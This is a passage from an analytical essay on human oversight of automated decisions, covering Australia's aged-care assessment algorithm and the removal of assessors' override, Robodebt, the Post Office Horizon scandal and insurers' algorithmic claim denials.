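Ben Green doubts that such rules can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect, because they cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong or correct it without adding errors of their own. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system by pointing to the employee who is supposed to catch the flaws, and they let the agency and its supplier blame her when she does not.

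Poland's job centres offer some support for his first claim. From 2014 they used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Staff could change the profile, and did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Researchers pointed to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

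An override rate cannot show why staff agreed with a program, but it limits how many errors they can have corrected. Suppose the program gave 10 people in 100 the wrong profile. Staff who changed 0.58 profiles in 100 could have corrected at most 0.58 of those ten mistakes, or about 6 per cent. They could have corrected half of the mistakes only if the program was wrong in no more than 1.16 cases in 100, which would be remarkably accurate for a short computer-based interview. This does not prove that the staff were careless, and nobody established the right profile for each person. But their review was a weak safeguard unless the program was rarely wrong.

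ProPublica reported in 2023 that a program at the American health insurer Cigna compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for them, and passed mismatches to company doctors to reject. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine claims, and that the reviews usually came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. A rejection could still leave the patient with a bill.

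The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. A program gives them a risk score based on official records. For a time, a technical fault caused it to show some of them wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that the workers were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the score.

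Nobody had told these workers that the scores were faulty. But they had heard the caller's account and could check the family's records, so a score that did not fit the case stood out. The comparison shows that they caught some of the program's technical mistakes, but not whether their final decisions were right for the children, which would be much harder to measure.

Two studies from 2025 examined discrimination by AI systems, a kind of mistake that a case file does not reveal. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests before fairness. Kyra Wilson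 and colleagues at the University of Washington gave 528 people recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured applicants of one race. Participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates without AI or with a neutral system, but with a biased system they chose the applicants it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time.

These results fit with the Allegheny study better than they first appear to. If a program confuses one man with his brother, an employee who reads his file can notice. But if it marks down every applicant from one group by a few points, each file looks normal, and an employee would have to compare hundreds of them to see the pattern. Even conscientious reviewers of individual cases are badly placed to do this. Someone has to examine the whole system, as the lawyers and experts in Missouri did before the state cut people's home care.

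As a remedy, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. This would have stopped Cigna's arrangement if the insurer had been a public agency and had published its average review time of 1.2 seconds per case. Green's objection to relying on human oversight is weaker when reviewers hear from the person concerned, because they may learn facts that the program lacked.

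### Real review and signing off

The Amsterdam judges, the European guidelines and the evidence on reviewers point to much the same requirements. A reviewer needs enough time for each case, and an office can calculate the time available by dividing its staff's hours by the number of cases. An employee with 60 cases and six hours has six minutes for each. If the office gives her 600 cases in the same six hours, she has 36 seconds for each, and the office has in effect decided that she will confirm most of them unread.

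The reviewer also needs information that the program did not supply. In Allegheny this came from the caller's account, for the fourth Uber driver it came from an interview, and for Mr D it would have come from the tribunal's ruling. Without it, she can only judge whether the output looks plausible, as wrong outputs often do.

A reviewer must have the power to change the result herself. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance of March 2025 says that reviewers must be able to overrule an algorithm and must actually do so when this is warranted. If a reviewer can only refer a doubtful case to another department, the person concerned has to hope that somebody there will look at it. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the Dutch regulator also said in the Uber case that human review counts only if it can alter the outcome.

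Offices most easily overlook the requirement that a reviewer should not be worse off for disagreeing with the system. Suppose that confirming an output takes one click, while rejecting it means spending ten minutes writing reasons for a supervisor. A reviewer who handles 60 cases and disagrees with 10 adds 100 minutes to her day, while a colleague who agrees with everything goes home on time and has better figures. The office can still truthfully say that its staff are free to use their judgement. The Platform Work Directive addresses the more serious version of this problem by protecting people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no such protection.

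An organisation could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by deliberately repeating what happened by accident in Allegheny. It could add 200 invented cases with known mistakes to their ordinary work, without letting the results affect anyone. If the reviewers caught 150, the low override rate would reflect a program that makes few mistakes, but if they caught only six, the organisation would have to stop describing them as a safeguard.

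## Officials who may not change the result

That kind of test would achieve little among the people who assess older Australians for care at home. A program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much the government will pay for a person's care. Assessors may notice that it has given someone too little help, but since November 2025 the federal health department has told them to accept its result.

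### The interview and the two algorithms

The Support at Home program helps pay for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening for older people who want to stay in their own homes. The government hires outside organisations to assess applicants. In December 2024 it awarded them five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, the national audit office's proposal for an audit.

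An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the IAT. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs, and the tool includes 11 validated tests. The assessor uses the ones that suit the person, such as a mobility index or a depression scale.

One algorithm then sets the funding level. In internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, officials describe three steps. The algorithm works out what the person can do, then how far her present help meets her needs. It then adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a separate home support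 programme, or a finding that she is ineligible for ongoing home support. The levels run from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times article. A result one level too low costs someone between about $5,300 and $20,000 a year, or roughly $100 to $385 a week.

A separate algorithm puts applicants into priority categories, which affect how long they wait for funding. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Everybody faces a long wait, and HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding. That figure shows how much a place in the queue matters, but it doesn't measure how often the algorithm puts people in the wrong category.

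### A button for other purposes

The IAT has an override function. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual, which allowed assessors to use the override to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as the one for people near the end of life. They were not to use it to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

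Officials prepared a script for telephoning the assessment organisations that day. If the tool recommended level 5, the assessor would accept level 5. The script came with answers to likely questions. One question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although they should consider using the culturally appropriate tests in the tool. Another question began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors still exercised clinical judgement when they filled in the tool.

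An assessor who ignored the instruction could still press the override button, and the system would at least ask her for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise them with her employer as part of managing its contract. It promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted, but an assessor who overrode a level in good faith would still be creating a problem for her employer.

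Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that earlier guidance had promised assessors an override. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove it came before the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the new manual, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told journalists she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

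At the same inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm. One answer is that an assessor now acts like a witness, who reports what she has seen and leaves the conclusion to somebody else. But a judge can ask a witness about anything that seems odd, while the IAT contains only the questions its designers thought of.

### Whose decision is it?

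The *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) separates four decisions. Officials approve a person for services under section 65, classify them under section 78, give them a priority category under section 86 and allocate them a place under section 92. The funding level comes from the classification.

The department has given two accounts of who makes the classification decision. In an email of 14 October 2025, a senior official wrote that assessment delegates, who hold powers under the Act, decide the classification using the information in the IAT. But according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), published that December, a program makes the classification decision for ongoing home support, and the delegate makes only the other kinds of classification decision. Senior officials have also arranged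 for programs to decide priority and the allocation of places.

The December statement is a better guide to the law than the email, because the Act requires the department to publish it and it identifies the provisions one by one. The email was an internal summary written before the Act took effect. Legally, then, the level is the computer's decision, even though a delegate issues the outcome. Of the four decisions, only the approval of services clearly remains with a person, and that approval does little for someone the algorithm has found ineligible for ongoing home support.

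Legally, the decision still has an author. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Automating administrative processes* explains that the System Governor, the Act's name for the head of the department, is responsible for whatever the programs decide. The System Governor must take reasonable steps to ensure that the programs act validly, and can override a decision that "isn't correct". This resembles the arrangement for visas under section 495A of the Migration Act, and it has a similar weakness. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets the criteria for each level, and the department told assessors that these criteria allow no ongoing level other than the tool's. If so, any result that follows the criteria is correct, and the System Governor could correct a fault in the program but not a level that is too low for someone's needs.

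Senator Paul Scarr disputed the department's reading, telling the chamber that section 81-10 does not mention overriding (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*). He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would forbid assessors to overrule the result. The department could reply that a rule need not mention overriding if it leaves only one lawful answer.

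But the Rules set out only the first two steps of the algorithm, as an official explained in an internal email of 19 October 2025. The third step consists of regression equations, formulas that combine several facts about a person into one estimate, and the Rules do not contain them. Nobody could therefore have worked out every applicant's level from the Rules alone. Delegates had to treat part of the result as legally fixed, although the senators who examined the Rules had no chance to see the equations that fixed it. Citron found something similar in Colorado, where programmers made rules that no legislator had read.

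The same official thought that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The official probably meant that someone could write the formula down, and the Ombudsman that the public had not been able to read it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

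An assessor who accepts level 3 against her judgement can name the manual that tells her to, the department that wrote it and the contract that makes compliance matter to her employer, so this is not irreducible obedience. But at least until October 2026, she could not find out exactly why the answer was level 3. The applicant is worse placed, because the assessor who questioned her at home can neither explain the result nor change it.

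### The case for a fixed result

The department's main argument is that people with similar needs should get similar amounts of the limited money for aged care. If assessors could alter levels, the amount would depend partly on who did the assessment, and a generous assessor would be spending money that someone else in the queue was waiting for. Officials add that they built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments and will keep monitoring its results.

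This argument is serious, but it depends on how often the algorithm and the assessors are right, which the 22,000 assessments do not show. Like the officer who handled parking permits, assessors might add more errors than they correct, since someone who has just met a frail and frightened man may well lean towards giving him more.

A three-month trial that began in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The reviewers mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect anyone's funding. They also wrote that their opinion depended on the department being free to leave the final decision to a person. Their review did not cover whether the system would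 perform well enough to do without that person.

The reviewers noticed gaps as well. Two incontinence scales and a depression scale were each completed by fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or about 660 people at most. The others probably did not meet the criteria for taking them, but this left few examples of people who did. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

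According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to design such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they go on to need, and check whether the care they received produced good results. The designers instead asked experts to estimate how much support each pattern of answers called for. The article found no public evidence that anyone had compared the algorithm's levels with the services people really needed. Each of the 11 tests has its own rate of error, and the errors compound when the tool combines the results.

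The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The reviewers' advice would have produced the missing evidence. Suppose that for six months the algorithm and a delegate had independently recorded levels for the same 10,000 people and had disagreed about 1,500 of them. A panel of clinicians could then have looked at 300 of the disputed cases without knowing which level came from the algorithm. If the panel had preferred the delegate's level in 200 of them, letting delegates override the algorithm would have meant about 500 fewer wrong levels among the 10,000. If it had preferred the delegate's level in only 100, overriding would have meant about 500 more, and the department would have had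 a good reason to forbid it.

### One formula, many assessors

Consistency is also harder to achieve than the argument assumes. An algorithm gives the same level whenever it gets the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same woman. One visits on a good morning and notes that she showers by herself, while the other asks her daughter and learns that she has fallen twice this month. The formula would then give her different amounts of money depending on who visited, and neither assessor may correct the result.

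The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government, noted at its February 2026 meeting that inconsistent training of assessors "results in differing assessments". According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications and had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts.

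That same month, after the Guardian reported complaints that the tool was "cruel" and "inhumane", the department replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to mean that any mistake was the assessor's fault. The department did not put it so bluntly, and it was right that poor answers produce poor results. But Monique Ryan, an independent MP, pointed out that the output could be "entirely wrong" even if the assessor's input was right. The department holds assessors responsible for the answers but forbids them to correct the result, which makes them close to what Elish calls moral crumple zones.

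The instruction may also tempt assessors to get round it. An assessor who thinks level 3 is too low cannot replace it, but she controls the answers that produced it. If she marks a man as slightly less steady on his feet than he is, he may get level 4. This would help him, perhaps rightly, but it would make the record false. The department would then count his case as one where the assessor and the algorithm agreed, so its monitoring would miss the mistakes it is meant to find. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens, and it would be difficult to detect.

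### What reviews have changed

Someone unhappy with her level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to review the decision. Liao reports 989 such requests since the IAT became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. If those 989 arrived by early June, the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 141. Still, if assessors kept up the previous year's pace of 200,000 assessments, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review.

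By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. Liao does not account for the remaining 65.

Of the 224 decisions that the department affirmed or changed, it changed 59 per cent. People with the strongest complaints are the most likely to ask for a review, so this high rate does not mean that the algorithm is wrong 59 per cent of the time. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have got a better level through a fresh assessment, and others may have given up.

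The figures also do not separate two kinds of success. A reviewer might correct an answer that the assessor recorded wrongly and get a higher level from the algorithm, or might accept every answer and still think the level too low. If section 81-10 binds the reviewer as the department says it binds delegates, only the first kind is possible. The Hindustan Times article adds that applicants often do not know the reasoning behind their score, so they may not be able to say whether they object to an answer or to the formula.

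The government instead changed the procedure for one group, people with motor neurone disease. It announced a priority pathway for them on 3 June 2026, after the tool had repeatedly failed to register how quickly they were getting worse. This helped patients for whom an individual review might have come too late, but not people with rarer illnesses that progress as quickly and have no campaign behind them. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the problems that are "all too often accelerating decline".

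### The Senate, the minister and the Ombudsman

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) names its sponsors as the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Senator Pocock. Under the bill, a qualified assessor could overturn a result she believed understated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm's result was wrong could ask for a reassessment.

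According to Aged Care Insite, the bill lets assessors raise a result but not lower it. There is a good reason for this, since leaving a sick person without help is usually worse than giving them slightly too much. But overrides could then only increase spending. Unless the government added money, some people would get a higher level of support while others waited longer for theirs, and the bill's supporters need an answer to that.

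Labor opposed the bill, which still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own mechanism for human oversight. Earlier, when an interviewer asked whether a human could override the classification, he had avoided a direct answer and said that "an algorithm is just a process". The government then set up an escalation pathway that lets assessors refer a complex case to the department if the classification level does not seem to fit. UA.News reports that the Ombudsman doubted this was enough.

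On 16 October the government announced another route of review for people in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, whose report is due in the first half of 2027.

The Ombudsman published his own report ten days after that announcement. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He wrote that it did not, and "may still not, understand key components of the legal framework it created" (quoted in Orange City Life). The department's two accounts of who makes the classification decision are a fair example. He also found that it had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One was for plain explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules behind automated decisions, and the other was for a body to monitor and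 audit those decisions.

The most important of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Others concern an independent review, clearer information about how to challenge a result, and stronger audits. The department only "noted" the recommendation about delegates and pointed to its escalation process. The report gives limited support for the override, because the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or count how often they were wrong. He found that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, but he did not find that assessors would do better.

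In November a Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations, and it too asked for an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report, which the committee has postponed until November 2027.

The escalation pathway and the Ombudsman's proposal both put a person back into the procedure, but they give the power to change the level to different people. The proposal would let a delegate change it before the applicant received it. Under the pathway, an assessor who has seen the applicant's bathroom and watched her get out of a chair has to persuade an official who has done neither. The pathway is better for consistency, since a small team in the department can treat similar cases alike. It would work well if referrals were rare and quick, but if the algorithm is often wrong, the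 team would soon have its own backlog.

### A discretion that the software left out

Australian job seekers who lost their income support automatically had almost the opposite problem. The law required officials to use their judgement, but the software bypassed them. The cancellations came from the Targeted Compliance Framework, which checks whether people receiving unemployment payments attend appointments and look for work.

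Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) counts 964 automatic cancellations, while Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports more than 1,000 incorrect ones. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the Ombudsman found the cancellations under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act unlawful. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), the two agencies responsible accepted all seven of his recommendations, including one to correct automation errors quickly.

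The remedies differ. The agencies could restore the officials' judgement by changing the software to match the law. In home care, reprogramming the override button would not be enough, because no delegate would have the legal power to use it, at least on the department's own reading of the Rules.

This affects what an audit can find. According to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, the employment department commissioned a review of whether the rules in the framework's code could be traced to the law. Such a review is well suited to catching a discretion that programmers left out. The first two steps of the home care algorithm might pass it easily, because the Rules contain them, but that would not help a woman whose level was set too low. The regression equations would be harder to trace to the law.

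### A mandatory tool that leaves the result open

An office can require its staff to use a program and still leave the decision to them, as with disability examiners in the United States. State agencies decide most initial claims for federal disability benefits on behalf of the Social Security Administration, which made the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) mandatory for their examiners. The tool leads the examiner through the questions set by federal rules, such as whether the claimant's condition is severe and whether she could still do her previous work. The examiner records a finding and the evidence for it at each stage, and the tool combines these entries into a written explanation.

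eCAT therefore controls the order of an examiner's reasoning but does not calculate the answer. This is no guarantee of a good decision. An examiner who has already made up her mind can fill in the stages to suit, and a fixed sequence of boxes may encourage stock phrases. But a claimant who loses has reasons from a person who could have decided otherwise, and anyone who looks at the case again can see the stage at which they disagree with the examiner.

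Australia could combine the two designs. The algorithm would propose a level, and a delegate who chose a different one would have to record what the algorithm had missed. The department could then compare assessors and question those who overrode the algorithm unusually often or with poor support, which would address much of its concern about consistency. The IAT already asks assessors for a reason when they use the override function, so the software could start collecting these explanations as soon as the law let delegates act on them.

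## Whether appeals correct the machine

A delegate's recorded reasons help an older person only if someone rereads them, usually because she has asked for a review. The health department changed more than half of the aged care decisions it reviewed on their merits, but few people had asked for a review. That record is reassuring only if the people who did not ask had little to complain about and the department also corrects whatever caused the mistakes. Robodebt in Australia, the Post Office's Horizon system in Britain and insurers' refusals of care in the United States offer better evidence on both points.

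### How averaging created debts

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in each one. Higher earnings mean a lower payment. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using an automated process to find people who had reported too little. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

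Suppose an allowance pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) A student works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then goes back to her course, earns nothing, reports no income and receives the full $500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Earning $1,000 in a fortnight would reduce the allowance by $450, half of the $900 above the limit, so the department concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It asks her to repay $5,850, although she owes nothing.

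Under these rules the apparent debt is *n* × 0.5 × (*Y*/26 − 100), where *Y* is her pay for the year and *n* is the number of fortnights she received the allowance. The formula has no term for what she earned in those fortnights.

People who claimed all year could also end up with false debts. A man who earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is entitled to nothing for the first and $500 for the second. Averaging gives him earnings of $1,000 in each, which would entitle him to $50 each time, so he seems to owe $400. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed it for the royal commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings were unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

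A debt requires an overpayment in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot show. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* says that the system in effect shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipients. The department looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café that had since closed. If she could not find them, the department treated the debt as confirmed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people could not answer the letters at all because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

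### Losing case by case

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had sent Mr D's visa application back to Home Affairs, could also set aside a debt. For people who reached it, the tribunal met most of the five conditions for a working point of contestation, and it often ruled in their favour. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, gave the first of five decisions explaining why debts based on averaging were unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister's account of the findings, reports at least 424 tribunal cases that went against averaging.

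The department accepted these tribunal decisions for the people who had appealed but went on averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the cases public. By accepting each defeat, it kept the tribunal's reasoning from other recipients, who might have used it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, so the 424 cases amount to fewer than one per thousand victims.

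An outside investigation did not stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined it in early 2017 and concluded in April that it complied with the law. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It classed both officials' conduct as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred to it. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

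In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a case for Madeleine Masterton, but the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then acted for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken towards a debt calculated by averaging. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone, and a few days later it conceded *Amato v Commonwealth*. The Federal Court declared by consent that the department could not have been satisfied on the basis of averaging that Amato owed the money.

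Thirty-two months had passed since Carney's first decision. The government later promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a further $112 million in compensation, less than $300 each for roughly 400,000 people. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, found evidence that had not been available to the claimants, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations are meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions.

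### The Post Office's figures

In Britain many local post offices belong to self-employed *sub-postmasters*. From 1999 the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to make up the shortfall. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself, since English law allows private prosecutions.

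The standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their negligence, carelessness or error. On a natural reading, the Post Office had to show that money was really missing and that the sub-postmaster was to blame. In practice it relied on Horizon's figure to show both. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. When the Post Office sued him for about £25,000, he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court held that, because he had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He lost, and the costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

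Defendants in criminal trials faced a similar difficulty. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Its repeal that year left a presumption that such evidence was accurate, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a team of academic researchers, traces this presumption to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

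Courts presume that software was working, but the Expert Witness Institute (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster saw only her own screen, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence she needed, including Fujitsu's records of known faults.

Taken together, the cases offered some evidence that the Post Office's Horizon software might be faulty. Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions of sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, against 90 in the preceding 11 years, an increase from about 8 a year to about 56. The Post Office could answer that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, and the totals alone cannot rule this out. But a sevenfold rise was a good reason to test the software, and a jury was unlikely to learn of it in any single trial.

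### Two judgments and an Act of Parliament

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 sub-postmasters sued together. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that their contracts did not allow the Post Office simply to treat a shortfall as a debt. In December he found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the early version of the system was not "remotely robust". The claimants' expert had by then examined Fujitsu's log of known errors, which no sub-postmaster could have seen at the counter. The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants with about £12 million, little more than £20,000 each.

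*Bates* was a civil case and did not overturn any convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, but by January 2024 the courts had overturned fewer than 100 of the more than 900 convictions. Some of those convicted had died, and others did not want to go to court again. Parliament then passed an Act that quashed convictions in bulk on 24 May 2024, by which time someone convicted in 2000 could have waited 24 years.

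A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their families, and concludes that at least 13 people may have killed themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites it in calling for urgent reform of the presumption.

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device captures or records. The Law Society Gazette reports that the ministry is concerned cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. That is reasonable, since few people want an engineer to testify about the clock on every shop camera. But the line between recording and generating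 may be hard to draw. Horizon, for example, both recorded stamp sales and generated the balance, so a fault in the record would have made the balance wrong.

Computer Weekly reports that the former barrister Stephen Mason has proposed a code of practice for judges and lawyers, which experts would keep up to date. Requiring prosecutors to disclose the log of known errors would be cheaper than making them prove reliability afresh in each case, and it would have helped sub-postmasters considerably. In September 2026, after Keir Starmer's government had left office, the official page still listed the Ministry's call for evidence as closed, without an outcome, so the presumption seems to remain in force.

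### Who ended the nursing care?

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. About half of its members belong to *Medicare Advantage* plans, which private insurers run. The insurers often require *prior authorization*, which means the patient or her doctor must get approval before treatment.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it used the program in place of doctors to end cover for their care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses,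 therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not refuse it. Only about 122 physicians can refuse it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility.

The program could affect the outcome even if a physician made every decision to refuse cover. Suppose it predicts 17 days of care for a woman who needs 30, and her coordinator therefore schedules weekly reviews from day 16 instead of day 30. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending her cover, the two extra reviews before day 30 give her an almost 10 per cent chance of losing it too early.

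The patient also has to decide whether to appeal before she knows much about the refusal. UnitedHealth Group states that a facility gives patients a standard notice when cover is about to end, but that patients receive the detailed explanation "only if a member appeals". Federal rules govern both documents, so the company is not solely at fault.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the patients argue that the company had broken a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Medicare patients normally have to complete the appeals process before suing, but Tunheim waived that requirement because the patients had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile, according to Snowbeck's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty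 AI to deny coverage advances*.

In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the company's internal AI review board and the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators. UnitedHealth may withhold the program's data, rules and source code, because the remaining claims are about who decided, not whether the predictions were accurate. Either side could therefore win without anyone testing the predictions.

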